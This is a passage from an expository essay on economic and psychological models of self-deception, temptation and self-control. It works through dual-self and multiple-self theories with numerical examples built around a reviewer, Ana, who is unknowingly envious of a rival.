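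Readers of Alexander's post objected that the model could explain almost anything. One compared it to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to make their theory fit. Another pointed out that Alexander had not explained how the two parts could have evolved, and that without this constraint a theorist can give them whatever motives fit the data. Evolving a better ability to lie would also seem easier than evolving a whole conscious mind to believe the lies. Alexander replied that a person who couldn't signal good intentions would have failed socially, and that he knew of no simpler model of mental conflict that didn't skip the difficult parts. He admitted he had wrongly assumed that his readers already accepted the premises.

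Others thought he had made the unconscious too much like a conscious person, with coherent goals and sophisticated plans. One reader compared consciousness to a business park in which the public relations department is only one tenant. For example, people filter out background noise while reading, which has little to do with their reputation. Some people also pursue openly selfish goals, which is odd if the conscious part of the mind exists to make them look noble.

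The beggar example also has a simpler explanation, which requires only one mind. Refusing someone face to face is awkward, and a person may avoid it for the same reason he doesn't answer a telemarketer's call.

Alexander admits two gaps in his model. He can't predict when the conscious part will openly criticise the unconscious part, as when a nervous passenger says that flying is safe and her fear is stupid. He also can't explain how the unconscious part learns things that only conscious reasoning could work out, for example, that a shouting man with a countdown timer is a threat to the plane.

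One reader derived the prediction that, if effort serves mainly to impress, people should show less akrasia when they must reach a goal to impress anyone than when being seen working towards it is enough. Alexander mentioned an organisation that many people volunteered to help, though few carried out the projects it gave them. This fits the prediction, but people also volunteer because they underestimate the work.

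### Negotiating partners or wildfires

A year later Alexander himself argued that most unconscious drives don't have aims. He described a dieter who craves the cookie in front of her. If the cookie were still in the shop, she would feel no urge to press a button that put it straight into her stomach. She would gladly press a button that removed her craving. A boy who wants to be an astronaut, by contrast, would press a button that made him one, but would refuse to press a button that removed the wish, because then he would never go into space.

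Alexander concluded that the boy has a preference while the craving is only a tendency, so trying to strike a fair bargain with the unconscious is like negotiating with a wildfire. Foresters let some fires burn to prevent worse ones, not out of fairness to the fire. A dieter might allow herself an occasional cookie for the same reason.

The buttons are a useful test of whether a motive is an aim, but some real cravings pass it. One commenter pointed out that someone who wants heroin will invent new ways of getting it. Another hated his procrastination but avoided trying cures because he was afraid they might work. His unwanted desire led him to protect it, much as the boy protects his wish to be an astronaut. However, both people knew what they wanted, so neither case involves a disowned motive.

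### Lotz's dual agent

The hidden part need not be selfish and can have the same aim as the conscious part. In *An Economic Approach to the Self*, Lotz (2011) gives both parts the aim of the person's wellbeing. Two rational agents with the same aim and information would choose the same action, so she makes them interpret the situation differently.

In her account, the unconscious constantly scans sensory input, passes some of it to the conscious part, and watches for danger. It breaks a scene into small features and compares them with harmful situations from the person's past. It has almost no sense of time, so it responds to an old situation as if it were happening now. The conscious part sees less but recognizes it as belonging to the present. Ana's hidden part might match her rival's confident tone to that of a classmate who once humiliated her, and try to protect her from the rival.

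Applied to Ana, the model starts from the best score, *b*, which a fully informed Ana would give. Her conscious part makes a random error, *e*, so on its own it would give *b* + *e*. The hidden part on its own would give *h*. Lotz assumes that the person maximises a weighted sum of wellbeing as the two parts see it, in which the hidden part has weight *w*. If each part's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual score and the one it favours, the best compromise is the weighted average of the two:

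*score* = (1 − *w*)(*b* + *e*) + *wh*

Rearranging this gives her main result:

*score* = *b* + (1 − *w*)*e* + *w*(*h* − *b*)

The reviewer's score equals the best score, plus noise, plus the hidden part's weight times the hidden part's chosen score minus the best score. The noise averages out over many reviews, but the last term doesn't. If a rival's papers deserve a 7, the hidden part would give them a 3, and its weight is 0.25, the reviewer's scores for those papers will average about 6.

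| Ana's reading of the paper | Conscious judgement | Hidden part's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 1 | 6 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Accurate | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Too generous by 1 | 8 | 3 | 6.75 |

If harsh and generous readings are equally common, her average is 6, one point below the fair score. Lotz proposes measuring the bias by averaging many similar actions and comparing the average with the best action once it is known. If many people's hidden parts react to the same trigger, the bias will also remain in the average of a whole population.

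Measuring the bias doesn't reveal what caused it. Ana's average of 4 could come from a hidden part that wants a 3 and has a weight of 0.75, or from one that wants a 1 and has a weight of 0.5. A single reviewer with no hidden agent would also give the same scores if she gave a quarter of the weight to a fixed conviction that these papers deserve a 3. Lotz adds a claim about where that conviction comes from, which her equation can't confirm.

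A 2013 version of the paper gives two remedies for the bias. One is to compensate for it. Ana would have to aim at about 8.3 to end up at 7, since a quarter of the weight still goes to the 3, and she would have to keep doing so because the hidden part recreates the bias each time. The other is to find out what the hidden part is reacting to and teach it that the old danger is over, which Lotz takes to be the purpose of psychoanalysis. She sees something similar in anger, which often disappears once expressed. On her account, expressing it shares the hidden part's information with the conscious part. But anger also fades when people get tired, so this is weak support.

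### Why the first model is not a game

Lotz gives two reasons against modeling the divided mind with game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Only one body acts, so the parts don't make separate moves. The parts are also unaware of each other, and since each takes its own reading to be true, neither has reason to expect the other to want a different action.

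These assumptions keep the model simple, but they also mean that the hidden part lacks one feature of a second agent. It has its own information and a stable aim, but it never responds to what the conscious part does. If Ana started aiming at 8.3, the hidden part would still favour a 3.

*A dynamic model of interactions between conscious and unconscious* (Lotz and Gosselin, 2012) drops both assumptions. It gives each part its own action, and in one version the hidden part knows how the conscious part will react. The paper's example is a man who likes company but feels a sudden strain whenever he has the chance to go out. Lotz and Gosselin treat the strain as a move by a hidden part that sees outings as dangerous. They want to explain where the strain comes from, whereas an ordinary economist would count it as a drawback of going out.

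Suppose he wants to go out four evenings a month, and each unit of strain, *s*, makes him drop one of them. He goes out *g* = 4 − *s* times. If the hidden part produces strain in proportion to his outings, so that *s* = *kg*, his outings settle at *g* = 4/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 0.5, he goes out about 2.7 times a month. A hidden part that foresees his reaction does better by producing more strain than this. For one choice of the model's other parameters, it cuts his outings to 2.

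If each part responds to what the other did the month before, he goes out, the strain rises, he stays at home, the strain fades, and he goes out again. With *k* at 0.5, his monthly outings run 4, 4, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2.5, 2.5, moving towards 2.7. With *k* at 1, they repeat 4, 4, 0, 0 forever. With *k* above 1, the swings in the model grow without limit, which Lotz and Gosselin interpret as a real disorder. A hidden part that plans ahead usually steadies the cycle, because it also lowers the number of outings he wants. He may not notice that he has lost anything unless he remembers what he used to enjoy. This change in what he wants resembles the surgery on values in Dai's model, except that here it follows from the hidden part's calculations.

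In *From Rationality to Irrationality*, Gosselin, Lotz and Wambst (2015) add the body as a third agent. They imagine a student who becomes sleepy, bored or hungry whenever he starts to study, although he has slept and eaten well. The hidden part can make the work itself unpleasant, or alter his bodily needs so that he doesn't notice the interference. If the parts care only about the present, each one undoes what the others have just done, and his behaviour cycles. If they care about the future, the cycles may shrink or grow, depending largely on how sensitive the conscious part is to the others' actions.

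The strategic models, unlike the first one, predict that Ana would swing between generosity and harshness if she resolved to be kinder to her rival. Once she gave his work higher scores, she would find his next paper harder to review fairly. But people who make resolutions often keep them for a while, tire and start again, so cycles alone aren't good evidence of a strategic hidden part. The case for one is also thin. Lotz and Gosselin argue that dreams, phobias and psychosomatic illness show that people can't control their unconscious, but even if they can't, it doesn't follow that the unconscious anticipates what they will do.

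### One person who forgets

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain self-deception as a game too, but the players are one person at different times. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), they start from *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to what happens now. Someone may plan in the autumn to start a project in the spring, but then find the effort too unpleasant. She would be less likely to give up if she could make her later self more confident, so she has a reason to forget bad news about her ability.

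She can't choose to forget, but she can make forgetting more likely. She can avoid reminders, dwell on praise, distract herself, or look for reasons to dismiss whoever brought the bad news. Like Mele's Don, a researcher in one of Bénabou and Tirole's examples finds reasons to dismiss a critical referee. Ana might do the same with her rival. If his work is excellent, her chances of success in the field are lower, so forgetting how good it was would encourage her. When she later reviews his paper, she might then sincerely believe that he is mediocre.

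A later self who knew nothing about this habit would believe everything she remembered. Bénabou and Tirole assume instead that people know their memories are selective. If Ana remembers no bad news, she asks herself whether there was none or whether she has forgotten it. Let *q* be the probability that there was none, and *m* the probability that she remembers bad news when there is some. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there really was none, given that she remembers none, is

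*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose that *q* is one half. If Ana always remembers bad news, then remembering none means that there was none. If she always forgets it, remembering none leaves the probability of bad news at one half.

Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to her, and her chance of success is 80% if there was no bad news and 40% if there was. In the spring she values future rewards at 60% of what they are worth. The table shows the most effort she would put into the project, measured on the same scale as the reward.

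| | After bad news | After no bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Most effort worth making, judged in the autumn | 40 | 80 |
| Most effort she makes if she always remembers bad news | 24 | 48 |
| Most effort she makes if she always forgets it | 36 | 36 |

Forgetting helps Ana after bad news, when she accepts costs of up to 36 instead of 24. It hurts her when there was no bad news, because she can't be sure she hasn't forgotten some, so she gives up on projects costing between 36 and 48. A naive Ana, who forgot the bad news and believed there had been none, would accept costs of up to 48, including some too high to be worthwhile. Bénabou and Tirole therefore find that positive thinking can do more harm than good, even when a person has reason for it.

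Two people with the same character can also develop different habits. If forgetting is free and every cost between 0 and 100 is equally likely, Ana, with these chances of success, always forgets when she values future rewards at less than two thirds of their worth and always remembers when she values them at more than 80%. In between, either habit can sustain itself. Someone who usually forgets bad news distrusts her clear memories, so forgetting once more is unlikely to make her overconfident. Forgetting is more dangerous for someone who usually remembers, because she trusts her clear memories.

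Ana once knew the truth and no longer does, like the prankster in Mele's example who misled himself with a false diary entry, so no part of her knows it while another part is ignorant of it. This approach might explain disowned motives as well as false beliefs. In *Willpower and personal rules* (2004), Bénabou and Tirole assume that people remember their past motives imperfectly and infer them from what they did. Ana may have briefly felt envy while reading, forgotten it by the time her colleague asked, and concluded from her careful list of criticisms that rigour was her only concern.

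The account works best when the person has time to forget. If Ana gives a paper a low score minutes after opening it for the first time, the account requires her to have turned her attention away from its merits almost at once. Bénabou and Tirole allow for this by counting selective attention as a kind of memory management, though this brings their account closer to Mele's idea of a bias in how people handle evidence.

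### What could separate the two accounts

Several obvious tests can't distinguish a hidden agent from a selective memory. In lectures in 2017, Bénabou listed the signs of a motivated belief: it resists evidence, it responds to costs and stakes, and the person who holds it avoids information. Any strategic hidden agent would produce the same signs.

Asking Ana earlier would help a little in telling forgetting from a hidden agent. If she forgets her envy or the paper's merits, a question midway through her reading might catch them first, whereas a hidden agent would have kept them from her all along. Written notes might help too. Bénabou and Tirole quote Darwin, who wrote down unwelcome facts at once because he had noticed that he forgot them more easily than welcome ones. If Ana's scores became fair when she had her earlier notes in front of her, forgetting would be the natural explanation,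 although a cautious hidden agent might also score fairly with the notes in view.

A better test would give Ana a new decision after she has forgotten something relevant to it. Suppose that in March she hears a talk showing that her rival's method works better than hers but fails on noisy data. She understands the talk but has forgotten it by June. The journal then asks her to choose one more test for the rival's paper, on either noisy or sparse data. She is also offered a cash prize for predicting which test the method would fail, and does no better than chance. If the memory is really gone, her choice of test should be no better informed than her prediction. A hidden agent that still had the information would choose the noisy data.

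Ana might be acting only on a vague bad feeling about noise left over from the talk. One way to rule this out would be to have her review a friend's paper that uses the same method. A leftover feeling should push her towards the same test for both papers, but an agent that wanted to hurt the rival and help the friend would choose noisy data for the rival's paper and sparse data for the friend's. If Ana kept choosing this way over many papers and still failed to predict the results, something in her would be using the forgotten information for a purpose.

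Bénabou and Tirole treat forgetting as a real loss of information in their equations, so their model predicts that Ana would fail to do this. They add that the model is compatible with Freud's view that the unconscious keeps buried memories, and a buried memory might affect her choices. But its effect wouldn't change depending on whether she was dealing with a rival or a friend. The effect of Lotz's first hidden part probably wouldn't either, since that part reacts to resemblances with the past and makes no plans. Only Alexander's unconscious schemer and the strategic versions of the dual agent give reason to expect such a change.

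## Models of temptation and self-control

Economists' most detailed theories of inner conflict are about people who know both of their motives, such as a dieter who wants cake and also wants to lose weight. Some models divide her into successive selves, one for each moment. Others give her two selves at once, or treat her as a single self who needs effort to resist temptation. Several of these models describe the same dieter equally well, which makes it hard to show that a second self exists.

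### Successive selves

Suppose someone plans how best to use up a fixed stock of something over the coming years. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether she will still want to follow the plan later. The answer depends on how she discounts the future, meaning how much less she values a reward because it is delayed. If she discounts exponentially, each extra day of delay removes the same percentage of the value, and the plan will still seem best to her. Otherwise she will want to change it, even though she has learned nothing new.

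Strotz suspected that most people have a present bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a person who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, each time she could save, prefers one more small indulgence first.

Strotz described a person whose preferences change over time as a series of individuals with different interests. He compared her to brothers who live off an estate. Each year the oldest divides the proceeds, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Each cares about the others, but less than about himself. If she foresees what her later selves will do, she can restrict their choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew bind him to the mast. Economists call this *commitment*, which means removing an option in advance or attaching a penalty to it.

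Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, found a gap in Strotz's account. They imagined a man who wants fish for dinner when asked at three in the afternoon, but always wants meat by dinner time. Under Strotz's theory, he has no reason to favour fish when he shops at three, because each self is doing what it thinks best. By contrast, it makes sense for a man who orders too much food whenever he is hungry to phone in his order at three, because he himself regards his hungry judgement as a mistake. Commitment clearly makes sense only when a person sides with one of her selves against another, and someone who does that seems less like a series of separate people.

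### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases his account of these conflicts on animal experiments. Ainslie (2015) recounts that the value of a reward to a pigeon was roughly inversely proportional to its delay. Value therefore falls along a hyperbola as delay increases, steeply at first and then more gradually. Pigeons and people whose valuations follow this curve prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, but switch to the smaller one when it gets close. Pigeons and rats can learn to use devices whose only effect is to prevent them from switching.

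In a simple version of the curve, a reward's value is its amount divided by (1 + days of delay). Someone who can have 50 now or 80 tomorrow values them at 50 and 40, so she takes the 50. If both rewards were ten days further off, she would value them at about 4.5 and 6.7 and would prefer to wait for the 80. Her preference switches to the 50 when it is 16 hours away.

Now suppose she faces the same choice every two days and thinks of the whole series as one decision. The table shows what each policy is worth to her at the first choice.

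| Number of choices | Taking the smaller reward every time | Taking the larger reward every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **50** | 40 |
| 2 | **66.7** | 60 |
| 3 | **76.7** | 73.3 |
| 4 | **83.8** | 83.3 |
| 5 | 89.4 | **91.3** |

With five choices in the bundle, she chooses to wait. She is impatient mainly about the first reward, and in the later pairs, which are further in the future, she prefers the larger reward. Bundling would not help someone who discounted exponentially, because they would value the smaller reward more by the same proportion in every pair.

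She likes another policy even better, which is to take the 50 today and the larger reward every time after that. It is worth 101.3 to her, but she will have the same preference in two days. Bundling only works if she sees today's choice as a test case, so that taking the 50 now would lead her to expect to take it next time too. Ainslie calls the resulting resolutions *personal rules* and regards them as a truce between successive states of one person.

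He compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, applies the comparison to a smoker who would most like to smoke today and give up from tomorrow. Gold points out that the smoker's selves move one after another, like two farmers described by David Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Neither helps the other, because whoever helped first could not count on help in return, and both lose their harvests.

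The truce therefore depends on whether a lapse today really makes later lapses more likely. If it doesn't, giving up the 50 gains her nothing. Shefrin and Thaler thought a lapse often does have this effect, since restraint gets easier with practice and good habits break easily. Ainslie uses the same idea to explain an anecdote of Thaler's. Thaler imagined winning $300 in a football lottery and being told to invest it, which would raise his income by $20 a year for life. The advice seems absurd, although he would think it wrong to waste $300 of his salary. On Ainslie's account, spending a windfall sets no precedent, so Thaler can still expect to be careful with money in future.

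Gold objects that a theory of momentary selves leaves out the person who persists over time. Each self asks "What should I-now do?", and none asks what the person should do over her whole life. Gold suggests that the selves can reason as members of a team. Each works out which series of actions would be best for the person as a whole, then does its part. This gives a resolution some authority of its own, whereas in Ainslie's theory it has only the force of a threat. It also restores the whole person as a single agent who makes plans and carries them out.

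Successive selves are very unlike a hidden second agent. They have different aims, but each inherits the memories of earlier selves, and they never act at the same time. An earlier self can also know what a later one will want, as when a dieter knows that she will want cake tomorrow.

### A planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler thought Strotz had described changing tastes but left out self-control, which seems to require a controller and something for it to control, both present at once. They took this idea from Donald McIntosh, who had argued that self-control makes no sense unless the psyche contains several partly independent "energy systems". Their model, published in its final form in 1981, has one *planner*, who cares about the person's whole life, and a separate *doer* for each period, who cares only about that period's pleasure.

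Only the doer can spend money. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend everything at once. The planner can prevent this by imposing a rule that limits what the doer can do, such as buying an annuity or refusing ever to borrow, or by changing what the doer wants. Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of the second method as guilt: the more of it the planner produces, the less the doer enjoys spending, and the sooner the doer stops. Guilt also spoils some of the pleasure of the money the doer does spend, so the planner adds more only until the harm to the present doer equals the benefit to later ones. A strict rule avoids this loss of pleasure but works badly in emergencies.

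Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires someone to approve loans. The employee may judge borrowers as well as the owner does, but doesn't keep the profits and may become careless or dishonest. The owner can replace the employee's judgement with a scoring formula, allow discretion only in borderline cases, or check a sample of decisions. People use similar methods on themselves. Many once saved through Christmas clubs, which for years paid no interest but kept the money out of reach until December. Students turned down 3% government loans that they could have put in a savings account at a profit, probably because they had a rule against borrowing.

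Habits such as joining a Christmas club show that people give something up to restrain themselves. They are weaker evidence that the planner and the doers are separate agents. A person who knows she overspends when she carries cash has the same reasons to join a club whether or not her mind is divided in this way.

### Paying to restrain a short-lived self

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) give the planner and the doers the same tastes. The long-run self and each short-run self enjoy today's cake equally and differ only in that the short-run self ignores everything after today. In each period, the long-run self moves first and can change what the short-run self wants, which makes both somewhat worse off. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best.

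This looks like a game between many players, but Fudenberg and Levine prove that it is equivalent to a decision by one. A short-run self lives for a single period, so it has no reason to bargain, bluff or plan. It simply responds to the wants it has been given, and the long-run self can foresee the response. For any action, the long-run self can find the cheapest way of making the short-run self choose it. It is then as if the long-run self chose the action directly and paid that price, *C*, maximising

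*U* = Σ *δ*ᵗ⁻¹ [*u*(*y*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *C*(*y*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

Here *u* is the pleasure of taking action *a* in situation *y* at time *t*, and *δ* is an exponential discount factor. The proof assumes that self-control always reduces pleasure, that enough of it can produce any action, that small changes in wants or actions have small effects on pleasure, and that the long-run self can break a tie with almost no loss of pleasure.

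Suppose that cake gives the dieter 10 units of pleasure today, while fruit gives her 6, plus health benefits worth 6 to her now. Without temptation she would choose fruit, for a total of 12. With temptation, the effort of restraint reduces the value of fruit. If the reduction is a quarter of the 4 units of pleasure she gives up today, fruit is still worth 11 and she eats it. If the reduction is all 4 units, fruit is worth only 8 and she eats the cake. She resists whenever the reduction is less than half of the pleasure she gives up. Fudenberg and Levine also cite experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist while they had something else to keep in mind. They treat the extra mental work as increasing the effort of restraint.

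The model explains why people make commitments in advance. The short-run self doesn't care about next week's options, so the long-run self can get it to give up next week's cake with almost no effort. The model also explains why people spend small windfalls more freely than their savings. Someone at a bank can't spend her savings there, so she withdraws a sensible amount. If she unexpectedly finds a small sum in her pocket, she spends all of it.

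Fudenberg and Levine cite early brain-imaging studies in support of the two selves, but they say the model can equally well describe one self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. The short-run self is a poor candidate for a second agent because, although it has an aim, it has no private information and its only tactic is to take whatever it wants most.

### One self choosing a menu

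In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) model temptation without a second self. They consider someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at lunch. If she picks a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers, she reveals that she would rather not have the option.

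If she prefers a menu with both dishes to one with only the hamburger, she presumably expects to resist the hamburger. If she also prefers a menu with only the vegetarian dish to one with both, resisting must take her some effort.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if preferences between menus meet four conditions, two utility functions are enough to describe them. One function, *u*, gives the value of each dish when nothing else is available. The other, *v*, measures how tempting each dish is. The value of a menu is then

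*U*(menu) = max (*u* + *v*) − max *v*

At lunch she chooses the dish with the highest *u* + *v*. Her cost of self-control is the *v* of the most tempting dish on the menu minus the *v* of the dish she eats.

Suppose salad has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 1, and a burger has a *u* of 6 and a *v* of 4.

| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | What she eats | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu |
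|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 11 | 1 | Salad | 0 | 10 |
| Salad and burger | 11 | 4 | Salad | 3 | 7 |
| Burger only | 10 | 4 | Burger | 0 | 6 |

She eats the salad whenever it is on the menu, but having the burger there too makes her lunch worth 3 less. If the burger's *v* were 6, she would eat it, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 6, the same as the burger alone.

Three of the four conditions adapt standard assumptions of expected utility theory, including complete and transitive preferences, to menus. The fourth, which Gul and Pesendorfer call *set betweenness*, is new. It requires that if one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined are no better than the first and no worse than the second. The idea is that an option she doesn't choose can never help her, and can hurt her only by being the most tempting one available.

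This condition excludes some people. Someone who isn't sure what she will feel like eating may want both dishes on the menu. Someone else may rank the combined menu last, because eating a burger when she could have had salad would make her feel guilty as well as unhealthy. The condition can also exclude someone whose temptation grows as more desserts are offered.

In this model her preferences never change. In the morning she takes account of how much worse off the craving will make her, and at lunch she behaves as she expected to. Removing the burger therefore makes her unambiguously better off. This conclusion is harder to reach in Strotz's theory, because taking an option away from a later self who wants it makes that self worse off. The temptation function is also not much of an agent, because it ranks dishes but has no beliefs or plans.

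### The same preferences from two selves

Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, showed that a conflict between two selves can produce exactly the same preferences between menus. At lunch, a short-sighted doer wants the dish with the highest *v*, and a planner wants the one with the highest *u* + *v*. Each exerts some kind of mental effort to win, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

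With the salad and the burger, the doer gains 3 if the burger wins (a *v* of 4 instead of 1), whereas the planner gains only 1 if the salad wins (11 instead of 10). The doer cares more and so tries harder. In equilibrium, the doer spends 9/16 of a unit of effort and the planner 3/16, so the burger wins three times out of four. In the morning, the person values the menu by what she expects to eat:

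¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7

This is the value that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives, and the two models agree on every other menu as well. In one model she always eats the salad and suffers for it, while in the other she usually eats the burger. (The match depends on leaving the effort of the battle out of the morning's calculation, which Bénabou and Pycia do on the grounds that in the morning she cares only about what she ends up eating.)

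Someone who saw only which restaurants she chose could not tell whether she has one self or two. Watching her at lunch would show whether she sometimes gives in, which would separate these two models, since one of them predicts salad every day. But it would not show how many selves she has. A single self with an overwhelming craving on three days out of four, and none on the fourth, would also eat burgers three quarters of the time and value the menu at 7. And Fudenberg and Levine's two selves could eat salad every day, with the long-run self giving up some utility to resist the burger.

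Adding a third self to the model doesn't make the division visible in a person's purchases. In *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025), a central self called Ego divides the person's money between an impulsive self, Hot, and a more sensible one, Cold. Both like chocolate and ordinary goods, but Hot likes chocolate more. In one example, Hot would spend 70% of the whole budget on chocolate and Cold would spend 40%. Ego gives each of them too little to get the mixture it wants, so Hot spends all its money on chocolate and Cold buys no chocolate. Each self chooses more extremely than it would if it controlled the whole budget. But Ego's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, and their combined purchases are what a single shopper with that utility function would buy.

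The second self in Bénabou and Pycia's model may be real, but the model's success in reproducing these preferences is no evidence of that. They point out that their version fits how psychologists usually think about self-control, which is a reason to find it natural. Signs of conflict between the two selves, such as effort that rises and falls with what each has to gain, would be a better reason to believe in the second self.

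### An experiment with a forbidden story

*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) tests whether people pay to avoid temptations they expect to resist. Models of present bias usually imply that they won't, because in those models an option does harm only if the person takes it.

An experiment at New York University used gossip as the temptation. Each of 120 participants wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened its envelope in front of everyone and looked surprised. The participants then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second. At five unpredictable moments, the computer asked for the last number they had seen, and they were paid $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five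 answers.

Before starting, participants ranked three arrangements: doing the task with no access to the story, doing it with the story guaranteed, and deciding during the task. They could pay up to 50 cents or work up to ten extra minutes to get an arrangement they preferred. Half the time, the computer assigned participants to decide during the task regardless of their ranking, so Toussaert could observe people facing a temptation they had wanted to avoid.

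The most common ranking, chosen by 43 people (35.8%), put having no access to the story first, having the choice second and being made to read it last. This ranking suggests costly self-control. Toussaert also made a stricter count, which treated two arrangements as equal if the person would give up nothing to swap one for the other. On that count, 28 people (23.3%) gave this ranking, still about three times as many as random ranking would produce. Only 2.5% gave the ranking that standard present bias predicts, in which having the choice is no better than being made to read the story.

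Only one of the 43 guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Of these 43, 27 were randomly given the choice, and one read it. Of the 60 other people who had the choice, 15 read it.

Among these people, those who thought they were more likely to give in didn't pay more, as they should have if they were insuring themselves against a small risk of doing so. Curiosity made more difference. People with some interest in the story gave up an average of 20 cents to remove it, compared with 7 cents for people with no real interest. Resisting may also have used up attention. About 52% of the people with no access to the story answered all five questions correctly, compared with 32% of those who could have read it. But people's own rankings affected which group they ended up in, and the difference was only weakly significant once Toussaert allowed for this.

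The results favour Gul and Pesendorfer's model over Bénabou and Pycia's model of a battle between two selves, at least for these people. In the battle model, a tempting option makes a menu less attractive only if the person might give in, and almost nobody gave in or expected to. The results don't favour one self over two, because the long-run self in Fudenberg and Levine's model also loses utility by restraining an impulse and can succeed every time.

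Toussaert's results don't show that Gul and Pesendorfer's model fits everyone. On the first count, 41 people preferred having the choice to either of the other arrangements, which set betweenness rules out, though the stricter count halved that number. The sample was small, and the session lasted less than two hours, during which participants could only watch numbers or read one story. People trying to quit smoking have more time to weaken and more ways to do it. Toussaert suggests that models in which temptations are uncertain and people partly misjudge them may suit such settings better.

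### When the person disowns the temptation

All these people know roughly what tempts them. In *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, Embrey (2019) finds that most two-self models go further and assume that the deliberating self has complete information about the other self. Embrey quotes an earlier description of this assumption as "clearly unrealistic". The assumption is false by definition for Ana, who sincerely denies her envy.

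Some of Gul and Pesendorfer's theory still applies to her, because the rule that people choose the option with the highest *u* + *v* doesn't require them to know what *v* is. Suppose a fair score has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 1, and a low score has a *u* of 6 and a *v* of 6. She will give the low score, because its total is 12 and the fair score's is 11.

However, the theory's prediction about commitment no longer holds. The journal offers to have a colleague score Ana's rivals' papers for her. By her own standards, this is worth 10 to her and scoring them herself is worth 6, so she should be willing to give up a lot for it. But she expects to be fair either way and sees no reason to accept. Since economists measure *v* from people's preferences between menus, they would conclude that nothing tempts her. A dieter who underestimates her craving also misjudges her temptation, but she finds out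 when she eats the cake. Ana gives the 4 and believes the paper deserved it, so she does not discover her mistake.

Bundling fails for a similar reason. A rule such as "always review fairly" restrains Ana only if she can recognise a lapse, which is hard when she has a respectable criticism to justify every low score. The rule may even make things worse, because she has more reason not to notice an unfair review if admitting to it would shake her confidence in all her future ones.

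The planner's guilt and the long-run self's restraint both depend on knowing what the other self wants. A long-run self that didn't know about the envy would make no effort to resist it. Fudenberg and Levine's proof would also fail, because it requires the long-run self to foresee how the short-run self will respond. The model would then be a real game between players with different information. Embrey describes a group of such models, which treat errors of judgement as failures of communication between systems in the brain. These models are closer to a hidden second agent than anything in the theory of temptation, though a system can hold private information without acting to conceal it.

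External rules still work. If the journal hides authors' names and Ana can't guess them, her envy can't affect her reviews, whatever she believes about herself. She could also choose such a rule without discovering her motive. She could see the three-point gap in a spreadsheet of her last fifty reviews and ask not to see names, while still feeling sure that she isn't envious. Commitment requires a reasonable forecast of what one will do, and this can come from records or from other people. Ulysses, for example, had never heard the Sirens when he planned his ropes, but he had been warned about them. Even Ainslie's pigeons, which presumably have no theory of their own impatience, learned to use a commitment device after experiencing the results. Ana would have difficulty learning this way because her unfair reviews have no bad results for her.

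Menu choices could still provide evidence about a hidden agent. Suppose the journal lets reviewers freely choose, for each paper, whether to see the author's name. If Ana just doesn't know about her envy, she should be no more interested in the names on papers that might be her rival's than in the names on any others. If a hidden agent in her is planning to hold him back, it needs to know which papers are his, and she might find good reasons for wanting the name on just those papers. Ordinary curiosity about a rival would have the same effect, so the journal would also have to offer her the name after she submits her score. That would be enough if she were only curious, but an agent planning to lower the score would need the name beforehand.

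## How consistent parts make inconsistent choices

People break plans, reverse their preferences and occasionally choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Perhaps a person has several parts, each with sensible, stable preferences, and the inconsistency arises when those preferences are combined into one choice. Economists have proved that consistent parts can produce inconsistent choices in this way. Whether they do depends on both the parts and the rule for combining their preferences.

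### A vote among three aims

Suppose Ana has three motives when she reviews her rival's paper: fairness, envy and convenience. The paper is good, so fairness favours accepting it. Envy favours asking for revisions, which would delay him by a year, whereas after a rejection he could send the paper to another journal the next day. Convenience favours rejection, because she would only have to write one paragraph. If she accepted the paper she would have to check the final version, and if she asked for revisions she would have to reread it all.

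| Aim | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Accept | Revise | Reject |
| Envy | Revise | Reject | Accept |
| Convenience | Reject | Accept | Revise |

Suppose a majority of Ana's three aims decides between any two verdicts. Fairness and convenience rank accepting above revising, fairness and envy rank revising above rejecting, and envy and convenience rank rejecting above accepting. Ana's preferences therefore run in a circle, although each aim's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

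Her verdict now depends on which question she considers first. If she starts with accepting or rejecting, she prefers rejection, but then prefers revision to rejection, so she asks for revisions. If she starts with accepting or revising, she ends up rejecting the paper, and if she starts with revising or rejecting, she accepts it. Envy could therefore produce the verdict it favours just by affecting which question came to mind first.

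Ana could also defend each of these choices without mentioning envy. Her two respectable aims both favour accepting over revising. They conflict on the other two pairs, and each time envy determines which aim she follows, so she always has a good reason for her choice, like the participants in Norton, Vandello and Darley's hiring studies.

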